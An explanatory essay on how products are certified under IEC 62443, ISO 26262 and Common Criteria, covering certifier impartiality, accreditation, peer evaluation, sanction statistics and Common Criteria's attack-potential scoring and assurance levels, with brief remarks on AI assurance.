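# How Products Are Certified to IEC 62443, ISO 26262 and Common Criteria, and What Carries Over to AI

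## Standards, certificates and the parties involved

In product certification, an organisation independent of a product's maker and its buyers examines the product and states in writing that it meets published requirements. Buyers rely on certification when they cannot easily check a product themselves, as with a pump controller, a car's steering electronics or the chip in a bank card. Each of these has its own standard: IEC 62443 for the security of industrial control equipment, ISO 26262 for the safety of car electronics, and Common Criteria for the security of IT products.

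Insurers and others devised procedures for certifying high-pressure steam boilers after the boilers came into wider use from about 1800 and more of them exploded. In 1894 William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), which began by evaluating goods such as fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. Anderson and Fuloria trace this history in *Certification and Evaluation*, a 2009 paper from Cambridge University's Computer Laboratory, and give an economic reason for it: sellers know more about their products than buyers do, and certification exists mostly to narrow that gap.

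People seeking similar assurance about AI (justified confidence that a system does what its maker claims) have started to study the older fields. In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, interviewed experts from sectors including aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and cybersecurity. According to CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), certification was consistently among the last parts of a sector's governance to mature. Agreed standards and working methods of assessment had to come first.

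### From a standard to a certificate

A standard sets out the requirements a product has to meet. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual definition of a standard as a document for common and repeated use that its drafters agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. The primer uses a water pipe to explain the difference between performance and design standards. A performance standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test a sample. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which rules out a stainless steel pipe even if it is better.

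Conformity assessment is the work of finding out whether a product meets the standard. ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines the official vocabulary. A pump controller, for example, is a small industrial computer that starts and stops the pumps in a waterworks. To assess one, a testing laboratory might send malformed messages to its network port and record whether the pumps keep running. An auditor might check the maker's files to see how its engineers handle reports of security flaws. Somebody then reviews this evidence, decides whether it shows that the controller meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so, called an attestation. A test report alone is not an attestation, because it can record a result without anyone having concluded that the product conforms.

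Certification is attestation by a third party. The certification body decides whether to certify and issues the certificate. It may run its own testing laboratory or rely on someone else's. It may also repeat some of the checks later to see whether the certificate still holds, which is called surveillance. In accreditation, an accreditation body examines the certification body or the laboratory, under separate rules, and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent. ISO tells organisations choosing a certifier that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, so a product can be certified by a body that nobody has checked.

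Government approval is different because it rests on legal power. The US Federal Communications Commission does not allow radio transmitters onto the market without certification, and Carnahan and Phelps describe how it leaves the certifying to private bodies it has approved. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration likewise recognises and audits private laboratories that check products for use in workplaces. In both cases a private firm examines the product, and the agency's authority gives the result legal force. A certificate has much less force without a law or a contract behind it. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee of its own. It provides information to relying parties, the buyers, users, insurers, courts and regulators who may act on it.

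Products are certified to a standard under a scheme, a set of rules that defines which products are covered, which requirements apply and how assessors must work. The organisation responsible for those rules is the scheme owner. A standard can exist for years without a scheme, or have several. Even a detailed test method is not enough to make a scheme. For example, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) specifies how to evaluate components so that different assessors reach the same result, but its scope expressly excludes defining a complete certification scheme.

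### Who does the assessing

If the maker of the pump controller tests it in its own laboratory and publishes a declaration that it meets IEC 62443, that is first-party assessment. It is still first-party if the maker hires a consultant to do the tests, because the consultant acts for the maker and under its control, which is the deciding factor in the ISO/IEC definition. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration suitable where a non-conforming product would do little harm, or where the law penalizes selling one and provides a way to remove it from the market.

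A water company that plans to buy several hundred controllers may not want to rely on the maker's claims. It sends its own engineers to the factory to review the design files and watch the tests. This is a second-party assessment, meaning one done by somebody with a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC also counts consumer groups, and regulators who act on behalf of users, as second parties. The water company has good reason to be thorough, because it will suffer the consequences if the pumps stop. But the next waterworks cannot easily use its findings, and a small one could not afford the visit.

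In third-party assessment, the maker applies to a body that is independent of it and does not use pump controllers itself. If that body is satisfied, it certifies the product, and every waterworks can consult the same certificate. The maker usually pays for the assessment, which creates a conflict of interest.

Even if the assessors in all of these cases applied the same standard and ran identical tests, their results would deserve different degrees of trust. The outside body's results would not necessarily deserve the most. Anderson and Fuloria argue that plant owners should drive certification in industrial control, because they know their systems in detail and are liable when one fails. This argument is reasonable, though ABB, a supplier of control systems, funded Fuloria's research.

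### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. These bodies send delegates to technical committees, one for each field, which draft standards by consensus. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional society, works in a similar way, but its participants are individuals. Its ISA99 committee writes the 62443 series with an IEC working group, and ISA invites anyone to take part, member or not.

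Most people who help write these standards have employers with a stake in them. The people listed in the front pages of the first standard in the series (ISA, 2007) include staff of Siemens, ABB, Honeywell and Rockwell Automation, which sell control systems, and of ExxonMobil, Chevron and Procter & Gamble, which run plants that use them. For part 4-1, which covers how suppliers develop secure products, ISA (2018) lists working group chairs from Exxon and Honeywell and a task group leader from exida, a firm that certifies products. It is hard to see who else could write such a document, since the companies that build and run these systems hold most of the knowledge of how they fail. But the same companies will later have to meet the standard or sell certificates to it.

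None of these three bodies certifies products itself, though some other standards writers, such as UL, do. ISO issues no certificates and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with one. IEC and ISA are somewhat more involved, because each has an affiliated certification scheme. IEC's is the IECEE, a conformity assessment system for electrical equipment. According to IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019), the system appeals to manufacturers because they can use one test and one certification to obtain the marks of several countries. National certification bodies that belong to the system issue the certificates. NQA's *IECEE appoints Kiwa for the IEC 62443* reports that one of them, Kiwa, passed audits as both a certification body and a testing laboratory.

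ISA's counterpart is ISASecure, a scheme maintained by a non-profit subsidiary of ISA. Accredited certification bodies issue the certificates. ISASecure's members include plant owners such as Shell and Saudi Aramco, suppliers such as Honeywell and Schneider Electric, and certifiers such as exida and TÜV Rheinland. Honeywell and exida thus helped develop the standard, have a say in the scheme, and have a commercial interest in the outcome.

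### What the lock tests left out

High-security locks show what can go wrong when a committee decides what to test. In the United States, the category is defined by UL 437 and the Builders Hardware Manufacturers Association (BHMA) standard A156.30. Both require a lock to resist picking for a set time. Lockwiki's *UL 437* lists that standard's times for door locks as ten minutes for picking, ten for impressioning (working out the shape of the key from marks on a blank) and five for drilling.

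When Anderson and Fuloria wrote, neither standard tested for bumping. To bump a lock, an intruder inserts a specially cut key, applies a slight turning force and taps the key with a soft hammer. The pins jump, and for an instant they all clear the line at which the cylinder can rotate. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open this way. Their certificates were still accurate, because the locks had resisted picking for the required time.

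Anderson and Fuloria blame the vendors, who, they argue, had in effect written the standards and chose threats that they could deal with fairly easily. The foreword to BHMA's *American National Standard for High Security Cylinders* (2014) supports the claim about who wrote the standards, since it credits the standard to the association's members who manufacture the product, but it isn't evidence of their motive. According to ASTM International, another standards organisation, bumping had long been a locksmiths' secret and became widely known only when videos of it spread on the internet. A committee could have missed it or thought it too obscure to address.

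Later events are also inconclusive. ASTM International added a bump test to its padlock standard, and the committee member who explained the change worked for Master Lock, a manufacturer. He said lock companies had made many claims of bump resistance with no way to measure it. So manufacturers on a committee can close a gap in a standard as well as leave one open. Progress is harder to see for high-security cylinders. BHMA's *A156.30*, the association's summary of the 2025 edition, mentions decoding and picking among the tests of covert entry but not bumping, though it gives only examples of the tests.

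Marc Weber Tobias, a lawyer who has spent forty years defeating locks, goes further in Security Management's *11 Design Rules for More Secure Locks*. He writes that products meeting both UL 437 and A156.30 can still be vulnerable to attacks that the tests do not cover, especially combinations of methods. He is an expert, but his article is not independent support for Anderson and Fuloria, whose account of bumping draws partly on his work.

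Carnahan and Phelps use a coffee pot to illustrate how a product can meet a standard and still be dangerous. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, even a careful laboratory may certify a dangerous pot. Accreditation does not prevent this, because a competent certifier still applies the standard as written.

### The three standards

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for protecting industrial automation and control systems against attack. These systems include the controllers, sensors, networks and software that run factories, pipelines, power stations and waterworks, where an intruder could endanger workers or the public, halt production or harm national security. ISA addresses the series to the companies that make the equipment, the integrators who assemble it into working systems, and the plant owners who operate it. The series does not specifically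 address physical security, such as locks on control room doors.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, such as an airbag that fires on a clear motorway or power steering that pulls the wrong way. Carmakers use it in their own development and require it of their suppliers. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's electronics. A gap in the tests matters more when the threat is an attacker, who will look for it, than when it is a fault such as a worn sensor.

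Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is a framework for evaluating how well IT products such as smartcards, operating systems and firewalls resist attack. Government agencies developed it, primarily for their own purchasing, and banks and other card issuers also use it. Commercial laboratories do most of the evaluation. The vendor pays them, and a government authority regulates them.

The table lists each party's role. *Comparing ISASecure, IECEE and Proprietary ISA/IEC 62443 Certification Schemes* (Lin, 2026) explains that IEC 62443 has two main schemes, so the table gives it two rows. Some certifiers also sell certificates under their own rules.

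| Standard | Author | Scheme owner | Assessor | Certificate issuer | Typical buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443, through ISASecure | ISA99 committee with an IEC working group | A non-profit subsidiary of ISA | Accredited certification body and its laboratory | The same certification body | Oil, chemical, power and water companies |
| IEC 62443, through IECEE | As above | IECEE, part of IEC | Testing laboratory within the IECEE system | National certification body, such as Kiwa | As above, often in several countries |
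| ISO 26262 | ISO technical committee | No central owner; certifiers run their own programmes | The developer's own independent assessors, the customer or an outside firm | An outside firm, if the supplier wants a certificate | Carmakers and their larger suppliers |
| Common Criteria | Government agencies of the participating countries, with ISO and IEC | National governments | Licensed laboratory, usually commercial | National certification body, usually a government agency | Government departments, banks and other card issuers |

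The certificate in the Common Criteria row attests that an evaluation met the rules, not that the government approves the product, even though a government agency issues it. Each country's separate procurement rules determine whether a department may buy a certified product or must buy only certified ones.

ISASecure reports that many procurement teams ask suppliers for "62443 certification" without naming a scheme, a scope or the level of assurance they expect. ISASecure has its own scheme to promote, but the complaint is fair, because suppliers could answer such a request with certificates based on quite different examinations.

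## How certification bodies are accredited and supervised

ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012) sets out how any product certifier must work to be competent, consistent and impartial. It is meant to make it likely that two certification bodies examining the same pump controller under the same scheme will reach the same decision. DIN (2026), the German standards body, released the final draft of a new edition for public comment in August 2026.

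### A certification job from start to finish

When the maker of the controller applies, the certifier has to establish exactly what the maker wants certified and to which standard. It must also check that it has the people and equipment for the job, and decline if it does not. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), a form that IEC's certification systems use, reproduces these requirements clause by clause.

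The two parties then sign a legally enforceable contract. The maker agrees to give the certifier access to its records, sites and subcontractors, to keep a record of complaints about whether the product conforms, and to report without delay any change that might affect conformity. The duty to report changes matters a good deal for products that contain software, because a firmware update can alter a controller long after it was tested.

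Evaluation follows a plan and can include design review, testing, inspection and audits. The certifier may send some of this work to an outside laboratory, but it remains responsible for the results and must tell the maker beforehand so the maker can object. It may also use the maker's own laboratory if it manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results. The certifier reports every nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) to the maker, who can fix the problem and have the certifier check again. The standard does not limit how many times the maker can try.

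Whoever reviews the file and whoever decides on certification must have taken no part in the evaluation. One person may do both, so a job needs at least two people. An evaluator who has spent weeks with the maker's engineers may be inclined to overlook a doubtful result, and a colleague who was not involved has less reason to. But both work for the same certifier, so this rule does little about any interest the certifier has in keeping the client. The certifier can outsource the testing, but its own staff or those of a company it controls must make the decision.

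The certificate identifies the product, the scheme, the standard and any expiry date. A certifier that refuses a certificate must give the maker its reasons. Nearly everything else the certifier learns during certification is confidential unless the maker agrees to release it or the law requires it. If a water company asks whether a controller's certificate is valid, the certifier has to answer. But the company normally can't find out whether the controller failed twice before it passed, or whether another certifier turned it down.

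Supervision after certification depends mostly on the scheme. ISO/IEC 17065 itself requires periodic surveillance where the maker may keep putting a certification mark on its products. If the certifier later confirms a nonconformity, it can attach conditions to the certificate, narrow it to exclude the faulty variants, suspend it until the maker has fixed the problem, or withdraw it. The certifier must also have a procedure for complaints and appeals, and someone who did not work on the certification in question must decide them. Staff who have advised the maker or worked for it within the past two years may not approve the decision.

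### Impartiality and the consulting arm

A certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, and it may not offer consultancy to its clients. ISO's standard defines consultancy narrowly, as taking part in the design, manufacture, installation, maintenance or distribution of a product that is certified or about to be. The ban extends to any company the certifier controls, for example through majority ownership. Employees who have advised on a product may not review it or decide on its certification for a set period, often two years.

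The certifier must also continually look for other risks to its impartiality, including those from its ownership and finances, and show how it reduces them. It must give this information to a body, such as a committee, in which no single interest may dominate. If the certifier's management ignores the committee's advice, the committee can go to the authorities or the accreditation body. The committee's independence is limited because the certifier identifies and invites the interested parties.

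These rules are harder to apply to a group that sells both advice and certificates. Suppose one company in the group trains engineers in IEC 62443 and carries out gap analyses, which identify where a product falls short of the standard before its maker applies for certification. The controller's maker buys a course and a gap analysis from that company, then a certificate from another company in the group.

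The course is probably fine, because ACCREDIA (2016), Italy's national accreditation body, does not treat general training as consultancy as long as the trainer offers the client no specific solutions. ACCREDIA wrote this for certifiers of management systems (an organisation's policies and procedures for, say, quality or information security), but the same reasoning applies to product certifiers.

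Gap analysis is a harder case. Reporting that a controller accepts unsigned firmware is much like reporting a finding during certification, which ISO/IEC 17065 allows a certifier to explain. But an analyst who then recommends how to sign the firmware and store the keys is taking part in the design, and a client who has paid to learn about a problem is likely to ask for the remedy too.

If the analysis does amount to consultancy, the certifier may not own the advisory company that provides it. The outright ban does not apply if both companies belong to the same parent and neither controls the other. In that case, the certifier must keep its managers, reviewers and decision-makers out of the adviser's work, and keep the adviser's staff out of its own management and decisions. The certifier also may not market its certificates as linked to the advice, or suggest that certification would be quicker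 or cheaper for the adviser's clients.

So the group can comply if it is structured correctly. Its parent still earns money from both the certifier and the advisory company, and could lose advisory clients if the certifier kept failing them. An accreditation body could object, since the certifier has to manage risks from ownership and finance, but it would have to use its judgement because no rule clearly prohibits the arrangement.

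The rules for certifiers of management systems are stricter on this point. *Question 33.1 Impartiality*, published by European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, quotes the relevant clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under that clause, advice to a client from a company related to the certifier is a significant threat to impartiality, and the recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying that client. ISO/IEC 17065 has waiting periods for individuals but none for related companies. It is hard to see why advice on product design should require weaker safeguards than advice on how a company is run.

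According to EA's *Question 48.14 Management of CB's impartiality* (2024), a product certifier may also advise a client directly in a field in which it does not certify, provided that it assesses the risks to its impartiality.

### How a certifier becomes accredited

Whether a certifier tests products itself or sends them to another laboratory, the testing must meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories. The standard covers the reliability of individual results: whether the staff can perform the test, whether the method is valid for its purpose, whether the instruments are calibrated, and how the laboratory reports uncertainty. Accreditation to the standard is therefore evidence that a laboratory can measure something properly.

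Accreditation bodies have a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17011, in which ISO (2017) makes the same broad demands of them as of certifiers.

An accreditation assessment usually begins with the certifier's written procedures. Assessors then visit its office and review the files of finished jobs. They might check whether the person who signed a decision had also run the tests, or whether an evaluator's training matched the work. They also accompany the certifier's staff to a client and watch them carry out an audit or a test. This step, known as witnessing, is the only one in which the assessors see an evaluation take place instead of reading records of it. The certifier has to deal with any nonconformities before the accreditation body accredits it. ISO/IEC 17011 requires a full reassessment at least every five years, and on-site assessments normally take place at least every two years. *Cybersecurity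 accreditation in Germany* (2015), a trade article, describes yearly audits of ISASecure certifiers.

Accreditation is slow. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, accredited six certification bodies in 2025 and took an average of 346 days from application to decision, according to its *Overview of our activities*. Applicants pay for the assessment, and RvA (2025) set the 2026 rate for a lead assessor at €227 an hour. An accreditation body therefore depends on fees from the certifiers it assesses, much as certifiers depend on fees from manufacturers.

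Accreditation covers only a stated scope. For example, Palindrome Technologies, a US security testing firm, was already an accredited laboratory. On 30 April 2026, ISASecure (2026) announced that the International Accreditation Service and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had also accredited it to certify products under the ISASecure scheme. According to ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2026), its accreditation runs from 16 March 2026 to 1 June 2028 and covers four ISASecure certifications: components, industrial internet-of-things components, complete systems, and the way suppliers develop their products.

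The certificate does not list ISASecure's newest programme, which assesses plants in operation. The programme is therefore outside Palindrome's accredited scope, even though Palindrome had helped to develop it and its staff were among the first to complete the evaluator training. A buyer who reads only the word "accredited" would not know this. The certificate also omits what nonconformities the assessors found and whose work they witnessed.

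The announcement also describes Palindrome as guiding customers "through" certification programmes, including ISASecure. The rules allow Palindrome to explain the requirements and the procedure, but not to help a client redesign a product that it will certify. The phrase alone is not evidence of a breach, but an assessor would have reason to ask about it. The same is true of the word "consulting" in the names of some of the nine certifiers that ISASecure lists, since they may advise only firms whose products they do not certify.

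Palindrome Technologies (2026) announced in the same month that it had also been accredited to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets additional rules for bodies that certify to this standard.

### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies check each other. In Europe, EA evaluates a national accreditation body by sending a team drawn from the staff of others. The team reads the body's documents, visits its office and observes its assessors at work, sometimes while they are observing a certifier's auditor. The team agrees its findings with the body and writes a report. A small task force studies the report and makes a recommendation, and a council with one representative from each EA member makes the final decision.

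A body that passes can sign EA's multilateral agreement, under which the signatories accept each other's accreditations as equivalent. According to EA's *MLA Report 2025* (2026), 44 of its 47 members are signatories. Signatories sign separately for each kind of activity, and 38 have signed for product certification.

EA's teams carried out 17 evaluations in 2025 and recorded 106 nonconformities. The council considered 13 reports that year, and all 13 bodies kept their status. Between 2021 and 2025 there were 85 evaluations and one suspension, in 2021. A body can correct its faults and keep its status, so this record does not prove that the peers are lenient. But the signatories that vote on a colleague's status know that the colleague will later vote on theirs, which gives them a reason to avoid harsh decisions.

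Evaluators from other regions assess the regional associations. EA, for example, provided evaluators for its counterparts in the Americas, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Until the end of 2025, two global organisations ran this system. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification. A firm such as Palindrome, which tests and certifies, needed recognition under both.

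On 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced ILAC and IAF. It combined their two recognition arrangements into one and left peer evaluation with the regions (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026). Existing accreditations stay valid, and ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* expects the old ILAC and IAF marks to remain in use until at least 1 January 2029. The merger should make accreditation easier to understand for those who rely on it, but it adds no outside supervisor, so accreditation bodies are still evaluated only by one another.

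### The European Union's version

Palindrome could get its product certification accredited by two bodies because the United States has several that compete for this work. The risk is that a certifier will choose the one it expects to be easiest. The EU closed off this option with Regulation 765/2008. Each member state has one accreditation body, appointed by its national authorities, as EA explains. The regulation bars these bodies from making a profit or competing with one another, and a certifier normally has to apply in the country where it is established. According to the preamble, competition could turn accreditation into a commercial activity, when it is supposed to be the last level of control.

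The regulation also gives peer evaluation legal force. If an accreditation body has passed EA's evaluation, authorities elsewhere in the European Economic Area (EEA) must accept certificates and test reports from the bodies it has accredited. Outside the EEA, mutual recognition is an agreement among accreditation bodies, and regulators can decide whether to honour it. The EU is revising the wider legal framework for products, and EA wants it to keep the principles of the 2008 regulation.

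For some products, such as lifts and many medical devices, EU law requires an outside organization called a notified body to assess the product or the maker's quality system before the product goes on sale. A member state designates each notified body for a particular law and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. Accreditation is the usual proof of competence, but an accredited certifier can't do these assessments unless it has also been notified.

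Accreditation is not always necessary. Under Regulation 765/2008, a government may choose an unaccredited body if it gives the Commission and the other member states evidence of the body's competence. For medical devices, government authorities assess the bodies directly, together with experts from the Commission and other countries.

### How often accreditation bodies impose sanctions

An accreditation body can suspend an accreditation, withdraw it or reduce its scope. There seems to be no published rate for any of these, either worldwide or for certifiers of industrial control equipment, but some national bodies publish counts. *Sanctions*, from the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, gives quarterly figures going back to 2020, and the Dutch body, RvA, reports yearly. The table leaves out voluntary suspensions and withdrawals, and its Dutch figures cover only sanctions on an entire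 accreditation.

| Accreditation body | Period | Suspensions imposed | Withdrawals imposed | Certification bodies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKAS | July 2025 to June 2026 | 36 | 25 | 4 suspended, 2 withdrawn |
| RvA | 2025 | 2 | 3 | 1 suspended, 1 withdrawn |
| RvA | 2024 | 3 | 0 | 1 suspended |

RvA had 805 accreditations in force at the end of 2025, so it fully suspended or withdrew well under 1% of them. UKAS does not publish a total alongside its counts, so a rate cannot be calculated from them. Medical laboratories accounted for 17 of UKAS's 36 suspensions in the period.

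Organisations can also give up an accreditation or ask for a suspension themselves. Dutch organisations voluntarily gave up 39 entire accreditations in 2025, some of them because of mergers. In the United States, ANAB lists eight suspensions of management-system certifiers since 2022, and gives the reason as "voluntary" for six, financial for one and the conflict in Ukraine for the other. A certifier that expects a sanction may ask for a suspension first, so counts of imposed sanctions may understate how often certifiers fail to meet requirements. None of these counts can show whether sanctions are rare because certifiers are competent or because accreditation bodies are reluctant to punish paying clients.

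Outsiders can prompt an investigation by reporting an accredited organisation to RvA, but RvA rejected most of the reports it received in 2025, often because the person had not complained to the organisation first. RvA normally looks into a report it accepts at the organisation's next regular assessment, and orders an extra assessment only if the report casts serious doubt on the organisation's work. It planned five extra assessments for this reason in 2025, up from two the year before.

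## Common Criteria: evaluating an IT product against stated claims

Common Criteria laboratories need accreditation, and a national scheme, usually run by a government agency, also reviews their work on each product. Under the US scheme that preceded Common Criteria, the agency did the whole evaluation itself.

### From the Orange Book to commercial laboratories

By the early 1970s, US government users had noticed that whenever somebody fixed one security flaw in a commercial computer, another turned up. The government commissioned a report from James Anderson, a security consultant, who recommended moving the protection into a component small and simple enough to analyse and test completely. This led to the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, known as the Orange Book, which graded systems from C1 up to A1. Any computer that held information at different classification levels,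 such as secret and confidential inventory records, needed a certificate.

Engineers at a division of the National Security Agency (NSA) examined each system. According to Anderson and Fuloria, a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process and then often waited two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. The evaluators did not depend on the vendor for their income, but few vendors could wait that long.

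Europe's Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) followed in the early 1990s. Government laboratories kept the evaluations at the highest levels, and commercial laboratories did the rest. Vendors paid the commercial laboratories, and governments regulated them. ITSEC also separated which security functions a system had from how thoroughly evaluators had examined them, which an Orange Book grade had combined.

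After the Cold War the European model prevailed, and the participating governments merged the American, Canadian and European criteria into Common Criteria. The authorities hoped that extending evaluation well beyond defence would bring in more products and lower the cost. Evaluation did spread, notably to smartcards, but it is still expensive. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former US laboratory evaluator's survey of how evaluations fail, puts the usual cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars and the duration at months to years.

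### What the vendor claims

A vendor seeking a certificate first writes a Security Target, the document that states its claims. It describes the target of evaluation, the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. For a network firewall, which controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, the vendor might include the hardware, operating system and filtering software but leave out the cloud service that customers use to manage hundreds of firewalls. The vendor can also assign a function to the product's environment, for example by assuming that the customer's user directory will check administrators' passwords. The laboratory then assumes the directory works and does not test it.

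A Protection Profile sets requirements for a whole category of products, which makes it easier for buyers to compare two certified firewalls than if each vendor wrote its own claims from scratch. Firewalls can use the *Collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2020) from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US scheme run by the NSA, together with a module that adds requirements for filtering traffic. A draft of the profile went out for public review in September 2014, and the profile had reached version 2.2e by March 2020.

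The Security Target contains functional requirements, which cover what the firewall does, and assurance requirements, which cover the evidence that it does so. FCS_CKM is a family of functional requirements for managing cryptographic keys. Under it, the firewall must destroy keys that it no longer needs, and the vendor must demonstrate that it does. Destroying a key in flash memory is difficult because the memory spreads writes across the chip to limit wear. When the firewall's software overwrites a key with zeros, the chip may store the zeros somewhere else and leave the key intact.

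ADV_FSP is a family of assurance requirements for the functional specification. The vendor has to describe the firewall's security interfaces, such as its administration page, precisely enough for an evaluator to check each one against the claims. Patel reports that vendors often assemble this document from datasheets, which explain what a product is for but not how its interfaces behave. A better specification helps the evaluator judge how hard the firewall is to attack, though it doesn't make the firewall harder to attack.

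### From the laboratory to the certificate

The laboratory starts with the documents, checking that the Security Target is sound and that its claims match the profile, and reviewing the vendor's design evidence. Common Criteria's 471-page evaluator's manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), breaks each assurance requirement into checks that the evaluator must perform and record. NIAP also requires that the firewall's version of a cryptographic algorithm has already passed US government validation, if a validation programme exists for that algorithm.

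An evaluator then unboxes the firewall and follows the vendor's installation guide to put it in the evaluated configuration, the exact settings to which the certificate will apply. Much of the testing tries to make the firewall fail. The evaluator sends traffic that the firewall's rules should block, offers it one encryption method at a time to see which it accepts, and presents deliberately broken digital certificates. The firewall has to reject each digital certificate because of its deliberate flaw, since an unrelated error would also end the connection. After changing a setting, the evaluator restarts the device to check whether the change was saved.

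Each result needs evidence that would let a sceptical reader reconstruct the test, typically screenshots and a recording of the network traffic. A refusal can be hard to document. When the firewall rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only scrambled data and a disconnection, so the reader has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes.

The next step is the vulnerability analysis. For a firewall evaluated against a US profile, the evaluator searches public sources for known flaws that might affect it, works out which could apply, and tries to exploit them. Patel warns that buyers tend to imagine a much more ambitious test, in which skilled attackers spend weeks on the product.

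The laboratory writes all this up in an evaluation technical report and sends it to the national scheme. The scheme's reviewers, called validators in the United States, can question the results and ask for more evidence. If they are satisfied, the scheme issues the certificate and publishes the Security Target along with a shorter certification report. The technical report stays confidential, so a buyer can read the vendor's claims and the scheme's conclusions but not the record of the tests.

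### How evaluators score an attack

AVA_VAN, the family of assurance requirements for vulnerability analysis, has five grades. At grade 1, the evaluator looks for flaws that are already public. Grade 2 adds a search for weaknesses in the vendor's design documents, and grade 3 adds the source code. The search becomes more methodical at grades 4 and 5.

The grades also differ in how strong an attacker the product must withstand, which evaluators measure as attack potential. They assign points to an attack for the time, skill, knowledge of the product, access to the product, and equipment it requires, and a higher total means a harder attack.

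Suppose the laboratory finds a way to bypass the firewall's login by sending malformed messages to its administration port. The table shows the attack's scores on the methodology's general scale, first as the laboratory carried it out and then as if somebody had published a tool for it.

| Factor | In the laboratory | Points | With a published tool | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 4 | Three days | 1 |
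| Skill | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Documents available only under a confidentiality agreement | 3 | Public information | 0 |
| Access | A few hours on the administrators' network | 1 | The same | 1 |
| Equipment | Ordinary computer | 0 | The same | 0 |
| **Total** | | **14** | | **5** |

The total determines which grades the firewall can still pass:

| Points for the easiest attack | Attack potential needed | Highest grade the product can pass |
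|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | AVA_VAN.5 |

At 14 points, the firewall passes AVA_VAN.3 with the flaw still in it. The evaluator records the flaw as a residual vulnerability in the technical report, which buyers don't see. Once the tool is public, the unchanged firewall would fail every grade. Any tool that lets a less skilled attacker work faster has this effect.

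The scores are less exact than they look. If another evaluator judged that a proficient attacker could have carried out the original attack, the total would drop to 11 and the firewall would fail AVA_VAN.3.

### EAL1 to EAL7

An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) is a predefined package of assurance requirements. Each level includes nearly all the requirements of the level below it, often in a stricter form. The table uses the official level names from DIN's edition of the standard.

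| Level | Official name | Main additions | AVA_VAN grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The evaluator tests the product against a basic description of its interfaces | 1 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The vendor supplies an outline of the design and its own test results, and the evaluator repeats some of the tests | 2 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Testing covers all the security interfaces and the main internal parts, and the evaluator checks security at the development site | 2 |
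| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The vendor supplies a detailed design and makes its source code available | 3 |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally verified designed and tested | The vendor describes the design in a structured notation and shows that the code is well organised | 4 |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | The vendor writes a mathematical model of the security policy and keeps the internal structure simple | 5 |
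| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The vendor specifies the interfaces and the high-level design mathematically and proves that they correspond, and the evaluator repeats all of the vendor's tests | 5 |

None of these levels contains a functional requirement. A vendor could certify a firewall with a single security function, such as checking a password, at EAL6, while a rival could certify one with thirty functions at EAL2. The EAL6 certificate would give better reason to believe that the password check works, but it would provide no evidence about filtering, logging or encrypted connections, because the vendor never claimed them. Buyers need to read the Security Target as well, because the EAL is not a score for the whole product.

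A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", means that the vendor has added at least one assurance requirement from outside the package. The sign does not show which one, and the additions vary a lot in importance. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* announces a certificate for Blancco File Eraser, a program for deleting data securely, at EAL2 with the added requirement ALC_FLR.2. This requirement covers how the vendor handles reports of flaws, which is useful but does not make the evaluators attack the product any harder. The maker of a smartcard chip might instead add AVA_VAN.5 to EAL4, which on its own includes only AVA_VAN.3. The evaluators would then have to consider much more capable attackers than EAL4 alone requires.

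### Formal proof at the top levels

EAL6 and EAL7 are the only levels that require formal mathematics. At EAL6, the vendor must model the security policy mathematically and prove that the product cannot reach an insecure state within that model. EAL7 also requires formal mathematics for the interfaces and the high-level design. Neither level requires a proof about the source code.

Makers of smartcard chips routinely use formal models. A new version of Common Criteria could have interrupted this practice, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) included transitional rules that let certifications based on certain chip and smartcard profiles continue to use these models. A chip has a narrow purpose and sells in large numbers, so its maker can spread the cost of modelling over many units. Formal modelling is much less attractive for a firewall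 with millions of lines of code that change every few weeks.

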